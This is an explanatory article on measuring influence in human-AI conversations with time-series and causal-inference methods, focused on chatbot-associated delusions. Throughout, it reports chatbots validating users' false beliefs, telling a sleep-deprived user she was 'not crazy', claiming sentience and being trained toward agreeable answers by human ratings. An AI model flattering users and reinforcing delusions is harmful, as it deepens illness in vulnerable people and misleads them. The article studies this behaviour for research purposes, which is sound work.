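# Measuring Influence in Human-AI Dialogue with Time-Series and Dynamical-Systems Methods

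## What influence in a conversation means and why it is hard to read from transcripts

Influence in a conversation is the effect of a message on later messages by either speaker. Researchers have measured it between spouses, debaters and social media users, and more recently between people and AI chatbots. Most of their methods come from time-series analysis, the branch of statistics for measurements made in order, and from dynamical-systems theory, which describes how a system's state changes over time. An analyst labels each message in a transcript with a score or a yes/no code, such as "endorses a false belief", and then estimates the direction, strength and duration of influence from the sequence of labels.

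When a person and a chatbot both come to voice the same false belief over a long conversation, the chatbot may have influenced the person, the person may have influenced the chatbot, or each may have influenced the other. *You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes a 26-year-old woman who began using GPT-4o after a 36-hour sleep deficit. She wanted to know whether her brother, who had died three years earlier, had left behind an AI version of himself. The chatbot warned her that a full download of his consciousness was not possible, but it also listed his "digital footprints", described "digital resurrection tools" and assured her that she was not crazy. Some hours later she entered a psychiatric hospital with delusions. Her psychiatrists could read the chat logs, but it is still unclear from them who influenced whom, because she had brought up the idea herself and had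 pressed the chatbot to use "magical realism energy".

### The four pathways

In an invented example, a man tells a chatbot that the numbers on his shop receipts keep repeating and that somebody is sending him a message. The chatbot replies that the pattern is remarkable and may well be deliberate. He writes back that the same numbers appear in a bus timetable and says this proves it. The chatbot answers that the timetable confirms what the two of them had already worked out.

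Each message here is a turn, and a user turn together with the AI's reply makes an exchange, so the man and the chatbot have had two exchanges. Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, name four pathways along which a delusion can travel in such a conversation:

- **Human to AI** ("belief mirroring"): the chatbot calls the pattern deliberate because the man did.
- **AI to human** ("belief reinforcement"): the man goes looking in timetables because the chatbot encouraged him.
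- **Human to self** ("belief entrenchment"): he goes looking because he had already committed himself to the idea.
- **AI to self** ("self-consistency maintenance"): the chatbot treats the matter as settled because its own earlier reply did.

The first two are cross-influence and the last two are self-influence. They are hard to tell apart in a transcript because the man's second message comes after both his own first message and the chatbot's encouragement. He would also have written much the same words if he had checked the timetable before opening the chat.

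Close reading gives an analyst some evidence of influence. *Socioduality* (Çögenli, 2026) proposes a minimum unit of three moves: one party's move, the other's response, and a further move by the first party. A coder confirms the unit only if the response visibly depends on the first move and the third move visibly takes up the response; otherwise the coder marks it as failing the test or as indeterminate. In a small trial where language models coded three natural human-AI records, the remaining disagreements clustered on whether the third move had taken up the response, which is the step of most interest here. Even a clear case ("you're right, so I checked the timetable") shows only that the man took up the reply, since he might have checked anyway.

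### Two explanations of delusional conversations

Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2025), in *Technological folie à deux*, give the fullest statement of the view that people and chatbots amplify each other's false beliefs. The title refers to a psychiatric condition in which two people share a delusion and strengthen it in each other. In their account, chatbots learn to validate users because developers train them partly on human ratings, and raters tend to reward answers that agree with them. When a user voices a suspicion, the chatbot agrees fluently and with apparent authority, and the user becomes more certain. The chatbot then bases its next reply partly on the user's more certain messages, and the cycle repeats. Two of the researchers had seen similar cases in their own clinics, but the team concedes that causality is hard to infer from anecdotal reports and that much of the proposal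 is speculative.

The rival explanation is that the person would have followed much the same course regardless of what the chatbot wrote. People have long had delusions about radio and television without anyone concluding that these devices caused the illness. Mehta and colleagues cite Pierre and colleagues for this view, but that case report raises it without adopting it. Pierre and colleagues write that the chatbot's role "might be more coincidental than causal" if it merely encourages existing delusions, and they note that their patient relapsed three months later largely without encouragement from ChatGPT. She had a mood disorder, took prescription stimulants, had slept badly before both episodes and described herself as prone to magical thinking. However, they conclude that the chatbot clearly had a facilitating or mediating role in the first episode.

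The evidence from hospital records is inconclusive. Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, searched the notes of 215,712 patients at Vanderbilt University Medical Center and identified 28 whose chatbot use had, in the raters' judgement, worsened a psychosis. The raters classed the chatbot as an "amplifier" of existing symptoms in 18 cases and as a "catalyst" of new symptoms in previously healthy people in only 3. They classed no cases as "coauthor", the category for harmful narratives developed through repeated dialogue, which is closest to the loop that Dohnány and colleagues describe. The absence of such cases is weak evidence against a loop, because clinicians seldom record in progress notes who introduced which idea. Bergson and colleagues say that their design cannot establish causation, and they call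 for prospective studies that include chat logs.

If "amplifier" is the right word for most cases, both explanations are partly true of the same patients, because some of the illness would have developed anyway and the chatbot added to it. The dispute is then about how much the chatbot added, which has to be measured.

### Influence as prediction and influence as intervention

"The chatbot influenced the user" can be a claim about forecasting, meaning that knowing what the chatbot wrote improves a forecast of what the user will write next, beyond what the user's own earlier messages provide. Statisticians call this Granger causality, after the economist Clive Granger, who set it out in 1969. It can also be a claim about intervention, meaning that the user's later messages would have been different if the chatbot had sent a different reply at that point. A developer who wants to know whether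 changing the chatbot would help anyone needs the claim about intervention.

One speaker's messages can predict the other's without influencing them. A user might become more unwell over a night without sleep, with his messages growing longer and stranger well before any of them states a delusion outright. The chatbot continues in the same tone and endorses something delusional at two in the morning, and the user does the same five minutes later. Over many such nights, the chatbot's messages would forecast his very well, even if he had ignored them. Lack of sleep is a confounder here, a cause of both the supposed influence and its supposed effect. The order of events doesn't rule it out, because its effects happened to appear in the chatbot's labels first.

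A claim about intervention also needs an alternative to compare against. Mehta and colleagues point out that we can't conclude a reply did more harm than the alternatives just because it seems to encourage a delusion, since flat contradiction, the obvious alternative, often fails with deluded patients. They regard an experiment that manipulates the chatbot as the gold standard but judge it unethical for delusions this severe, so they rely instead on temporal dependence, which they describe as necessary but not sufficient for causal influence.

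### Some statistical vocabulary

A time series is a list of measurements in order. A labelled transcript gives two, $h_1, h_2, \dots$ for the user's messages and $a_1, a_2, \dots$ for the AI's replies. Each entry is 1 if the message endorses the delusion and 0 if it does not. The lag is the number of steps between two entries being compared, so $h_4$ and $h_5$ have a lag of 1. Autocorrelation is the correlation of a series with its own earlier values at a given lag. Conversations have a lot of it because a topic or a mood tends to last for many turns. But two series that both drift slowly can look related even when neither affects the other.

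A regression is an equation that predicts one quantity from others. To predict the user's next message, an analyst might write

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha + \beta h_t + \gamma a_t ,$$

where $p$ is the probability that message $h_{t+1}$ endorses the delusion. The numbers $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are regression coefficients. $\beta$ measures how much the user's own last message matters (self-influence), and $\gamma$ how much the AI's last reply matters when the user's last label stays the same (cross-influence). "Stays the same" covers only what the equation contains. On the sleepless night, $\gamma$ would come out positive.

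The left-hand side is the log-odds. Odds are $p/(1-p)$, and taking the logarithm lets the right-hand side be any number while $p$ stays between 0 and 1. Adding 1 to the log-odds multiplies the odds by about 2.72, and adding 2 multiplies them by about 7.39. In the logs that Mehta and colleagues studied, users endorsed a delusion in 15.3% of their messages, which is odds of about 0.18. An influence that adds 1 to the log-odds would raise that 15.3% to about 33%, and one that adds 2 would raise it to about 57%. The same coefficient changes the probability much less for a user who almost never voices the delusion.

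Likelihood is the probability that a model gives to the data that actually occurred. Suppose four user messages are labeled yes, yes, no, yes. A model that ignores the chatbot gives each of these outcomes a probability of 0.5, for a likelihood of 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.0625. A model that uses the chatbot's replies gives them probabilities of 0.8, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.8, for a likelihood of about 0.31. But a model with an extra coefficient can always fit at least as well as the same model without it. A likelihood-ratio test therefore takes twice the difference between the log-likelihoods, about 3.2 here, and compares it with what chance alone would produce. With one extra coefficient the usual threshold is 3.84, so this improvement is not significant (and four messages are far too few for the test in any case). Mehta and colleagues base their evidence for mutual amplification on a much larger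 test of this kind, which compares models with and without the AI-to-human pathway. The test measures whether including that pathway improves prediction, and a confounder that affects both the chatbot's replies and the user's messages can produce the same improvement.

### Earlier measurements of influence between people

These ideas are older than chatbots. In the late twentieth century the psychologist John Gottman recorded 73 married couples as each discussed a difficult subject for 15 minutes, and observers scored every round of talk by its positive signals minus its negative ones. Cook, Tyson and colleagues (1995), in *Mathematics of marital conflict*, a group that included Gottman and the mathematician James Murray, modelled such scores with a pair of equations, which Górecka, Foryś and Piotrowska (2015), in *Description of the emotional states of communicating people by mathematical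 model*, write as

$$W_{t+1} = I_{HW}(H_t) + r_1 W_t + a, \qquad H_{t+1} = I_{WH}(W_{t+1}) + r_2 H_t + b .$$

$W$ and $H$ are the wife's and the husband's scores. The term $r_1 W_t$ is the wife's emotional inertia, the part of her mood that she carries over from the last round, and the function $I_{HW}$ gives the effect of the husband's last score on hers. Without his influence, her score would settle at $a/(1-r_1)$, which is 2 when $r_1 = 0.5$ and $a = 1$. The husband's equation uses $W_{t+1}$, the wife's score from the same round, because she spoke first. A chatbot is in the husband's position because it answers the user's message in the same exchange.

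Cook and colleagues proposed to fit a couple's pair of equations under one set of conditions, simulate the couple under another, and then run experiments to test the simulation's predictions. They did not treat the fitted equations alone as proof of influence.

Alex Pentland's group at the MIT Media Laboratory took a more statistical approach. In *Learning Human Interactions with the Influence Model*, Basu, Choudhury and colleagues (2001) recorded five people playing a debating game for two hours and coded each of them as speaking or silent. Their model predicts a person's next state by taking a weighted average of predictions based on each participant's last state, and the weights are the "influences". In artificial data where two series copied a leader, the method correctly identified the leader. However, the weights are constant and the predictions are only averaged, so the model cannot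 represent an effect that appears only when two people do something together. The researchers had fitted the room with lights, projectors and hidden speakers so that they could later intervene in the conversation, but they did not use them in this study.

Pan, Dong and colleagues (2010), in *Modeling Dynamical Influence in Human Interaction*, review a decade of work with this model. They introduce influence with falling dominoes, where one event causes another, but define it as the dependence of each person's state on everyone's previous states, which is a predictive relationship. As validation, they report that the estimated influence among 23 people who wore recording badges correlated at 0.92 with those people's centrality in their social network. This is good evidence that the model's weights track social position, but it does not show what would happen if one of the 23 behaved differently.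 Pan and colleagues accept that the method has the limits of any observational study, but argue that the order of behaviour in time makes rival explanations less likely.

Other researchers have measured influence through linguistic accommodation, the tendency of speakers to drift toward each other's way of talking. *Mark My Words! Linguistic Style Accommodation in Social Media* (Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, Gamon and Dumais, 2011) measured it in 215,000 Twitter conversations between 2,200 pairs of users. For a class of words such as "maybe" and "perhaps", person B's accommodation to person A is the probability that B uses the class when replying to a tweet by A that used it, minus the probability that B uses it in replies to A generally. If B hedges in 36% of replies to A's hedged tweets but in 30% of all replies to A, B's accommodation is 0.06. Influence is then B's accommodation to A minus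 A's to B.

The subtraction controls for homophily, the tendency of people who talk to each other to be alike already, because it compares B only with B's own habits toward A. It controls less well for anything that varies over time within the pair. If both are uncertain about the same piece of news one day, both will hedge that day, and the measure will record accommodation even if neither is influencing the other.

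Inferred influence can also depend on what is measured. In *The Bayesian Echo Chamber*, Guo, Blundell and colleagues (2015) inferred who influenced whom in US Supreme Court arguments and in the film *12 Angry Men*, first from who spoke after whom and then from whose words others picked up. The two methods gave different networks, and they found the word-based one more meaningful. Their model gives each person a fixed inherent vocabulary and rules out self-influence. Ruling out self-influence is a reasonable simplification for a courtroom, but it would remove two of the four pathways from an analysis of chatbot conversations.

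### What changes when one speaker is an AI

People seem to adapt their language to models in roughly the way they adapt it to other people. *A model of rational interlocutors* (2026) cites a result that, in typed conversation, users converged toward one provider's language models at rates broadly similar to those in text between humans. *Accommodation Goes Both Ways* (2026) measured accommodation turn by turn in both directions and found an asymmetry between humans and models for every linguistic feature and language it examined.

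The timing of a turn carries information when the speaker is human, because a Twitter user can answer tomorrow or never, and a debater can stay silent. A chatbot nearly always replies, and within seconds, so whether and when it replies reveals almost nothing. An analyst has to rely on what the chatbot wrote, though the user's pauses are still informative.

A chatbot's reply also depends only on its recorded input (the conversation so far, any instructions from the developer or user, and any stored memories of earlier chats) and some randomness in the choice of words. A user's bad night can affect the reply only through what the user types. This leaves fewer possible confounders on the AI's side if the analyst has the whole input, but donated transcripts often omit some of it. In the study by Mehta and colleagues, even the chatbot model was unknown for 8 of the 19 people.

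Chatbots and users also differ in behavior. Dohnány and colleagues note that chatbots reverse their positions too readily when challenged and that a dissatisfied user can start a new conversation. Restarting cuts the AI-to-self pathway by removing the chatbot's earlier replies from its input, unless a memory feature brings them back, but the user still remembers the earlier conversation.

With the same model version and the full input, an analyst can rerun the AI on a logged conversation, change a single user message and measure how the distribution of replies shifts. This is an intervention in the strict sense. Dohnány and colleagues also used a second copy of a language model to simulate the user, but this method can reveal only how the AI side behaves. Nobody can rerun the person, who has already read the original reply and acted on it. Estimates of the AI's influence on the person therefore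 have to rely on either statistical assumptions about the log or experiments on new conversations.

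## Deciding which effect to measure

"The influence of the AI" could mean the effect of giving someone one chatbot instead of another, of a single reply at a critical moment, or of fifty encouraging replies in a row. These effects can differ in size and even direction, and data that are good enough to estimate one may be useless for another. The exact quantity a study sets out to estimate is called its estimand. Whether they work from logs or a new experiment, analysts should choose the estimand before the method, because a regression produces a coefficient even if no one has decided what that coefficient should measure.

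*What Is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* (Fresh and Shin, 2026), by two political scientists at Duke University, sets out the main choices. The paper is about experiments in which people talk to a chatbot and then answer a survey, but the same choices arise with transcripts of delusional conversations.

### Six effects of a chatbot

Fresh and Shin define each effect through potential outcomes, the values that an outcome would take under different treatments. In their running example, researchers randomly assign people to discuss politics with a civil or an uncivil chatbot and then ask about their attitudes to democratic institutions. If $Y$ is a person's trust in those institutions, then $Y(z)$ is the trust the person would report if assigned to condition $z$. Each person has both a $Y(\text{civil})$ and a $Y(\text{uncivil})$, and the effect on that person is the difference between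 them. Researchers see only one of the two, so they estimate the average difference over many people, with averages written $E[\,\cdot\,]$.

Six of the nine effects in their framework matter most here:

- Assignment effect, $E[Y(z) - Y(z')]$: how does trust change if researchers assign people to the uncivil condition instead of the civil one?
- Opening-message effect, $E[Y(m_0) - Y(m_0')]$: how does trust change if the chatbot starts with an insult instead of a greeting?
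- Policy effect, $E[Y(\pi) - Y(\pi')]$: how does trust change if people talk to one conversational system instead of another?
- Message effect, $E[Y(\mathcal{H}_t, m) - Y(\mathcal{H}_t, m')]$: after the same history $\mathcal{H}_t$, how does trust change if the next reply is $m$ instead of $m'$?
- Feature effect, $E[Y(d) - Y(d')]$: how does trust change if the conversation, or one message in it, is more uncivil?
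- Exposure effect, $E[Y(e) - Y(e')]$: how does trust change if the person receives ten uncivil replies instead of two?

A policy is the rule that turns the conversation so far into the next reply, and it includes the model and its instructions and settings. The assigned condition can include more than a policy, such as a scripted first message in the uncivil condition.

### The therapist and the troll

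Fresh and Shin imagine two people assigned to the uncivil chatbot. One is a 40-year-old therapist who soon steers the conversation back to civility. The other is a 22-year-old internet troll who replies with an insult, and the exchange escalates. Both have the same assignment, but only the troll has an uncivil conversation. The traits that produce this difference probably also affect their views of democratic institutions.

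To illustrate how this changes the estimates with invented numbers, suppose half the participants behave like the therapist and half like the troll. After a civil conversation, the therapists' trust would be 70 out of 100 and the trolls' would be 40. An uncivil conversation lowers trust by 10 points in both groups. The therapists keep every conversation civil, while the trolls' conversations turn uncivil only with the uncivil chatbot.

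Average trust is then 55 in the civil condition. In the uncivil condition the therapists stay at 70 and the trolls fall to 30, for an average of 50. The difference of −5 is a correct estimate of the assignment effect, because randomisation made the two groups alike. But this is only half the effect of incivility, since half the people in the uncivil condition never experienced any. An analyst who notices this might score the transcripts in the uncivil condition and compare the uncivil conversations with the civil ones. That comparison gives 30 − 70 = −40, four times the true effect. Most of it is the difference between trolls and therapists, because people were randomly assigned to a chatbot, not to a civil or uncivil conversation.

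Dividing −5 by 0.5, the share of conversations that the uncivil chatbot made uncivil, gives the correct −10. This method treats assignment as an instrument, a source of random variation in something that the researcher cannot assign directly. The result applies only to people whose conversations the assignment changes, who here are the trolls. The method also assumes that the chatbot affects trust only through incivility. Fresh and Shin consider this assumption hard to defend, because an uncivil chatbot may also make conversations shorter or more emotional. The division can also mislead if the uncivil chatbot makes some people more civil.

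### What the effect of a single reply requires

Most questions about delusional conversations concern particular replies. Let $M_t$ be the AI's reply in exchange $t$, and $\mathcal{H}_t$ everything that the two have written before it. To estimate a message effect from a log, an analyst needs three assumptions:

- Sequential ignorability, $M_t \perp Y(\mathcal{H}_t, m) \mid \mathcal{H}_t$: given the recorded history, which reply comes next is unrelated to how the person would respond to each possible reply. (The symbol $\perp$ means "is independent of".)
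- Consistency, $Y = Y(\mathcal{H}_t, m)$ whenever $M_t = m$: a given reply after a given history is always the same treatment. A chatbot's "I understand your concern" is reassuring after a respectful exchange and patronising after a string of dismissals, so a record that leaves out the earlier messages would mix two treatments under one name.
- Positivity, $\Pr(M_t = m \mid \mathcal{H}_t) > 0$: each reply in the comparison has some chance of occurring after that history. If a chatbot never insults anyone after ten friendly exchanges, no log can reveal what such an insult would do.

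Fresh and Shin doubt that these assumptions usually hold, largely because of sequential ignorability. That assumption is more plausible for an AI's replies, because they depend only on the AI's input and chance. If the policy is fixed and the log contains the whole input, hidden traits can bias a comparison of people with identical recorded histories only through what those histories leave out. Fresh and Shin in effect acknowledge this in an appendix. Nakamura and Imai (2026), in *GenAI Powered Dynamic Causal Inference with Unstructured Data*, reach a similar conclusion about texts that researchers assign at random. Sequential ignorability then holds by design, and the main difficulty is positivity.

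Long conversations almost never repeat word for word, so analysts can't compare people with identical histories. They instead replace the history with a summary, and time-series models usually use a very short one, such as the last few labels. Sequential ignorability must then hold given the summary alone, and hidden traits can again confound the comparison. For example, a user's strange phrasing may change the chatbot's reply and also predict how the user will respond, yet not appear in any yes/no label.

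Researchers can also choose an estimand with weaker data requirements. Zhang, Wang and Dhillon (2024) did this in *Causal Inference for Human-Language Model Collaboration* for people who edit a language model's drafts. The effect of one exact edit, such as "the prince proposed to the princess", is of little use when the next draft is about animals. They instead define the effect of a very small shift in style, for example toward formality, since a writer can make almost any text slightly more formal. Their treatment is the human's text, whereas Fresh and Shin study the opposite direction, but the same idea would work for an AI's replies.

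Nakamura and Imai change how often a feature appears. If it now appears with probability $p$ after a given sequence of earlier labels, they consider what would happen if it appeared with probability

$$q = \frac{\delta p}{\delta p + 1 - p},$$

which multiplies its odds by $\delta$. With $\delta = 0.5$, a chatbot that endorses a delusion in 40% of its replies at some point would endorse it in 25%. Where it never endorses one, $q$ is also zero, so the analyst doesn't have to guess about replies that never occur. "What if the chatbot endorsed delusions at half the present odds?" is also closer to what a developer could bring about than "what if it always did?"

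### Two sources of bias

The troll's conversation is an example of what Fresh and Shin call selection bias from endogenous histories, meaning histories that the respondent helped to produce. People who receive reply $m$ differ from people who receive $m'$, because their own earlier messages drew those replies. For people with the same recorded history, the bias in the observed difference is

$$\big(E[Y(m) \mid M = m] - E[Y(m)]\big) - \big(E[Y(m') \mid M = m'] - E[Y(m')]\big).$$

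The first bracket compares the people who received $m$ with everyone who shares their history, as if they had all received $m$. The second does the same for $m'$. Both are zero under sequential ignorability. If a chatbot endorses delusions mostly when users are already getting worse, and the recorded history doesn't capture this, the first bracket is positive for delusional outcomes and the endorsement will look more harmful than it is.

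The other source of bias is bundling, which means that a message has many features at once. Randomising the messages doesn't remove it. An uncivil reply may also be longer, be angrier or reveal more about who seems to be speaking, and a reply that endorses a delusion may also be warmer and more likely to invite another message. If researchers randomise whole replies, they can estimate the effect of sending one reply instead of another. But they can't attribute that effect to the endorsement unless the other features that affect the outcome are unrelated to endorsement, or unless they measure those features and adjust for them.

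How serious this is depends partly on how the analyst defines the feature. Nakamura and Imai require what they call sequential separability, meaning that a researcher can change the feature in a passage without changing the other features of that passage that the analysis adjusts for. This condition is plausible for a narrow feature, such as whether a sentence mentions a particular law. It fails for a passage's ideological orientation, because changing that necessarily changes the rhetoric and content, which then become part of the treatment. "Endorses the user's belief" is probably somewhere in between. A chatbot could endorse a belief coldly and briefly, but it could hardly do so while arguing against it.

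Position can also matter. Nakamura and Imai reanalysed an experiment in which about 4,000 people read short texts on whether the United States should support protesters in Hong Kong. The effect of mentioning an American legal commitment depended on where in the text it was mentioned. The texts were fixed, but if position also matters in live conversation, a single coefficient for "endorsement" averages the different effects of early and late replies.

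Counting uncivil or endorsing replies over a whole conversation solves neither problem. The bundling in the individual messages carries over to the count, which will also be higher for users who provoke more such replies.

### What the output of a time-series model can estimate

Fresh and Shin mostly measure outcomes after a conversation has ended, whereas in a time series the outcome is a label on a later message. *When are time series predictions causal?* (Carlson and Shephard, 2026) defines effects for this case. We forecast the user's label $k$ exchanges ahead twice from the same history, once assuming that the AI's reply endorsed the delusion and once assuming that it did not. The difference between the forecasts equals the average causal effect if sequential ignorability holds, meaning that the AI's choice, given that history, is unrelated to how the user's later labels would turn out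 under either choice.

The lag coefficient $\gamma$ from the earlier regression, which relates the AI's last reply to the user's next message, may therefore measure a message-feature effect. It gives the effect of endorsement on the next message, in log-odds, if the user's last label adequately summarizes the history and endorsement doesn't tend to occur with something else that affects the next message.

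Coefficients for older replies are harder to interpret. A regression that includes both the AI's reply from two exchanges ago and the user's message since then holds that message fixed, even though the reply may have changed it. Blackwell and Glynn (2018), in *How to Make Causal Inferences with Time-Series Cross-Sectional Data*, show that standard regressions of this type can give biased estimates of lagged effects for this reason.

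Analysts use an impulse response to follow the effect of one reply over several exchanges. It measures how each later value in the series changes after a one-off change. Carlson and Shephard interpret it as an average treatment effect, again under suitable assumptions about how the AI's replies arise. They also distinguish a total effect, which includes any change in the AI's own later replies, from a direct effect, which holds those replies fixed. The distinction matters when analysts add up impulse responses to estimate the effect of exposure.

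Suppose that both speakers' messages have scores for how strongly they endorse the delusion, and that, apart from noise,

$$h_{t+1} = 0.5\,h_t + 0.2\,a_t, \qquad a_t = 0.4\,h_t .$$

If one AI reply scores 1 higher than it otherwise would, the user's next score rises by 0.2. The AI's next reply then scores 0.08 higher, so the user's following score rises by 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.08 = 0.116, and the one after that by 0.067. These three increases in the user's score are total effects, and they sum to about 0.38. The direct effects are the increases that would occur if the AI's later replies did not change in response, and they are 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05.

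An exposure effect is the effect of a given sequence of replies on the user's score. If three replies in a row each scored 1 higher, the user's score afterward would be 0.05 + 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.35 higher, the sum of the direct effects. The 0.38 would be wrong here because it includes the AI's reactions to the user, and the AI's replies are already specified. An accumulated response can therefore estimate an exposure effect, but only if it leaves out those reactions.

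### What these outputs leave out

None of these quantities measures the effect of replacing one model with another. Carlson and Shephard change a single assignment, or several in a row, and keep the rule that generates all the others. Replacing the model changes that rule, and people may adapt to the new one. If the man with the shop receipts finds that his chatbot has become sceptical, he may stop showing it receipts, word his questions differently or go back to the old version. A coefficient estimated while the old model was running doesn't include these reactions.

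Economists know this problem as the Lucas critique. In *What Can Time-Series Regressions Tell Us About Policy Counterfactuals?*, McKay and Wolf (2023) explain that businesses and households generally react differently to an announced change in the monetary policy rule than to a series of surprise changes in interest rates. They also prove that estimated responses to surprises can be enough to estimate the effect of a new rule if the system is linear, people care only about the expected path of policy, and the researcher knows the effects of many different surprises, including news about future policy. Logs of chatbot conversations are unlikely to meet these conditions, so the safer way to estimate a policy effect is to randomise people between models. Even then, the policy has to stay the same throughout the study, which it would not if the developer updated the model halfway through or the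 chatbot used what it learned from one participant on the next.

Logs of chatbot use also cover only people who used a chatbot, so researchers cannot tell from the logs alone whether those people would have been better off without one. A label on a message describes only what the user wrote, so researchers have to measure separately whether the user still held the belief a month later.

The table below lists the estimand and the minimum data for each question that readers of such studies most often have. The first row is a forecasting question, which needs no causal estimand.

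| Research question | Estimand | Minimum data |
|---|---|---|
| Do the AI's replies help to forecast the user's next message? | None; a gain in prediction | Labels for both speakers, in order |
| What happens if we give people this chatbot condition instead of another? | Assignment effect | Random assignment to conditions, and an outcome for everyone assigned, including those who quit |
| Does a warning in the first message change the outcome? | Opening-message effect | Random opening messages with the rest of the policy unchanged, and an outcome for everyone |
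| Would replacing model A with model B reduce harm? | Policy effect | Random assignment to models that stay the same during the study, and an outcome for everyone |
| Would a different reply at this point have changed what the user did next? | Message effect given the history | The AI's full input, and different replies after comparable histories, ideally because researchers randomised the reply at that point |
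| Do replies that endorse a delusion make the user's next message more delusional? | Message-feature effect | Labels for both speakers, a good summary of the history, and measurements of other features such as warmth and length |
| Do ten endorsing replies do more than two? | Exposure effect | The same as for a message-feature effect, at every exchange, with sequences that contain different numbers of endorsing replies after similar histories |

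## Turning a transcript into data

To estimate the effect of individual replies, an analyst needs a series of labels for each speaker. Before fitting a model, the analyst has to decide what to score in each message, what counts as one time step, and what to do where the log doesn't alternate between two speakers. Each decision can change the estimated influence.

### What to score

The simplest label is a yes/no code, such as the one Mehta and colleagues use for endorsing a delusion. It gives the same 0 to a reply that argues against the delusion and a reply on an unrelated topic. A stance score separates the two, for example with −1 for contradicting the belief, 0 for not addressing it and 1 for endorsing it. Mehta and colleagues leave the effect of refusals and corrections to future work.

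An intensity score records how strongly a message expresses something. The man with the shop receipts might write that the repeated numbers are odd, then that somebody is sending him messages, then that he must obey them. On a scale from 0 to 10, these could score 2, 6 and 9. A yes/no code with its cutoff at 5 would record 0, 1 and 1, missing the rise from 6 to 9, which is probably the more dangerous change.

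Instead of a codebook, an analyst can use embeddings, lists of numbers that a language model assigns to texts so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. With embeddings, the analyst can track a theme that nobody anticipated, but the individual numbers are hard to interpret. The analyst can also score how similar each message is to the one before it. Mitiaeva and Xiao (2026), in *Talking Past the Machine*, average four such scores: shared vocabulary, rates of function words, markers of rapport such as thanks and hedges, and sentiment. Because each score describes a pair of messages, a rise over the conversation could come from either speaker moving toward the other, so the analyst still needs a separate series for each speaker.

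### Which clock to use

A time step can be a message, an exchange, a minute, or a turn by the speaker whose messages the model predicts. Mehta and colleagues use the predicted speaker's turns, so when they model the user, each user message is one step. An effect that halves in two user turns would halve in about four steps if every message counted as a step, so half-lives from different studies are comparable only if the studies use the same time step.

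Measuring time in turns suits the chatbot, because its reply depends on the text in its input and hardly at all on how long ago the user wrote it. For the user, the gap between turns may be twenty seconds or a night's sleep. If a reply's influence fades over hours, measuring in turns will average over very different effects. But measuring in real time requires timestamps, and 8 of the 19 people in the study by Mehta and colleagues gave their logs as PDF or Word files without them.

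Mitiaeva and Xiao instead measure time as the turn's position divided by the length of the conversation. This works well for comparing the shapes of long and short conversations but badly for estimating influence, because one step covers a different number of turns in conversations of different lengths. It also depends on the conversation's final length, which nobody knows when a message is sent.

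### Breaks, branches and long messages

Mehta and colleagues reset all influence to zero at the start of each conversation. This is correct for a chatbot without memory, but not for a user who opened the new conversation a minute later to continue the last one. The resets also limit how long an effect can be followed. The logs contain 4,761 conversations with a median length of 14 messages, so about half end within seven exchanges. An analyst with timestamps could fit the user's side twice, once with resets at every new conversation and once with resets only after a long pause.

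The logs also contain 209,526 chatbot messages but only 180,921 user messages, so the speakers can't have alternated strictly. Mehta and colleagues add up the labels of all messages that one speaker sends between two messages by the other. Three endorsing replies in a row therefore count three times, while the same text sent as a single long reply would count once. Merging consecutive messages before labelling avoids this inconsistency but discards any real effect of repetition.

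Edited and regenerated messages need more care. ChatGPT exports a conversation as a tree that branches wherever the user edited a message or regenerated a reply. For these logs, the researchers kept the branch that was current at the time of export, or the deepest branch if the file did not mark one. That branch is a good record of the AI's input, but it leaves out discarded replies that the user may have read and been influenced by. If a user regenerates a reply until the chatbot agrees, the kept branch also makes the agreement look like the chatbot's choice alone, when it was partly the user's. It is safer to keep the discarded branches and mark the turns where they occurred. The researchers also left out hidden messages, such as system instructions and tool output, which can affect the visible reply.

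Finally, AI replies are long, and a longer message is more likely to be coded 1 on a yes/no measure. If each sentence independently had a 2% chance of endorsing a delusion, a message of 5 sentences would be coded 1 about 10% of the time and a message of 40 sentences about 55% of the time. In the ChatGPT conversations that Mitiaeva and Xiao studied, the AI's side averaged 1,008 words and the user's 516. In their comparison set of conversations between people, the two sides averaged 63 and 60. Mitiaeva and Xiao divide their counts of politeness markers by message length. With a yes/no code, an analyst can instead label passages of similar length or include length in the regression.

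### Codes for delusional conversations

Mehta and colleagues took their labels from an inventory of 28 codes that an overlapping team wrote for the same logs. Some codes describe the chatbot's behavior, such as claiming to be sentient or attributing grand significance to the user's ideas. Others describe the user's behavior, such as expressing isolation or treating the chatbot as a person. A message counts as endorsing a delusion if it seems to express real belief in something impossible or highly implausible. Fiction, jokes and commonly held beliefs such as astrology do not count.

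A language model then labelled all 391,562 messages. For each code, its prompt contained a definition, the target message and the three messages before it. The model had to quote the words that supported its decision and give a score from 0 to 10. The researchers converted the scores to yes or no using a cutoff of 7 or 9, depending on the code.

To validate the labels, the team drew 20 messages per code, 10 that the model had flagged and 10 at random, and three people labelled each one without seeing the model's answer. The usual measure of agreement is kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement that chance would produce. Across all codes, kappa was 0.61 among the human raters and 0.57 between the model and the human majority. The model erred mostly by flagging too much, with 116 false positives and only 8 misses in 560 messages. Agreement varied widely between codes:

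| Code | Speaker | Kappa among human raters | Kappa between model and human majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expresses isolation | User | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| Has metaphysical themes | AI | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| Implies that it is sentient | AI | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| Expresses romantic interest | AI | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Endorses a delusion | AI | 0.60 | 0.49 |
| Endorses a delusion | User | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Misrepresents its abilities | AI | 0.38 | 0.25 |
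| Attributes grand significance | AI | 0.17 | 0.24 |
| Expresses non-romantic affinity | AI | 0.11 | 0.03 |

Each of these values is rough because it is based on only 20 messages. But the pattern makes sense, because people can point to the words in which a chatbot claims to have feelings, whereas to apply "grand significance" they have to judge where praise becomes grandiose. The two delusion codes, which the whole model of influence depends on, are in the middle of the table.

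The rarest codes needed checking by hand, so two researchers read every message that the model had flagged for suicidal or violent thoughts. They confirmed 69 of the 81 flagged for suicidal thoughts and 82 of the 133 flagged for violent thoughts. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) later reused 16 of the chatbot codes, with the same cutoffs, to test newer models.

### Agreement at the extremes and in the middle

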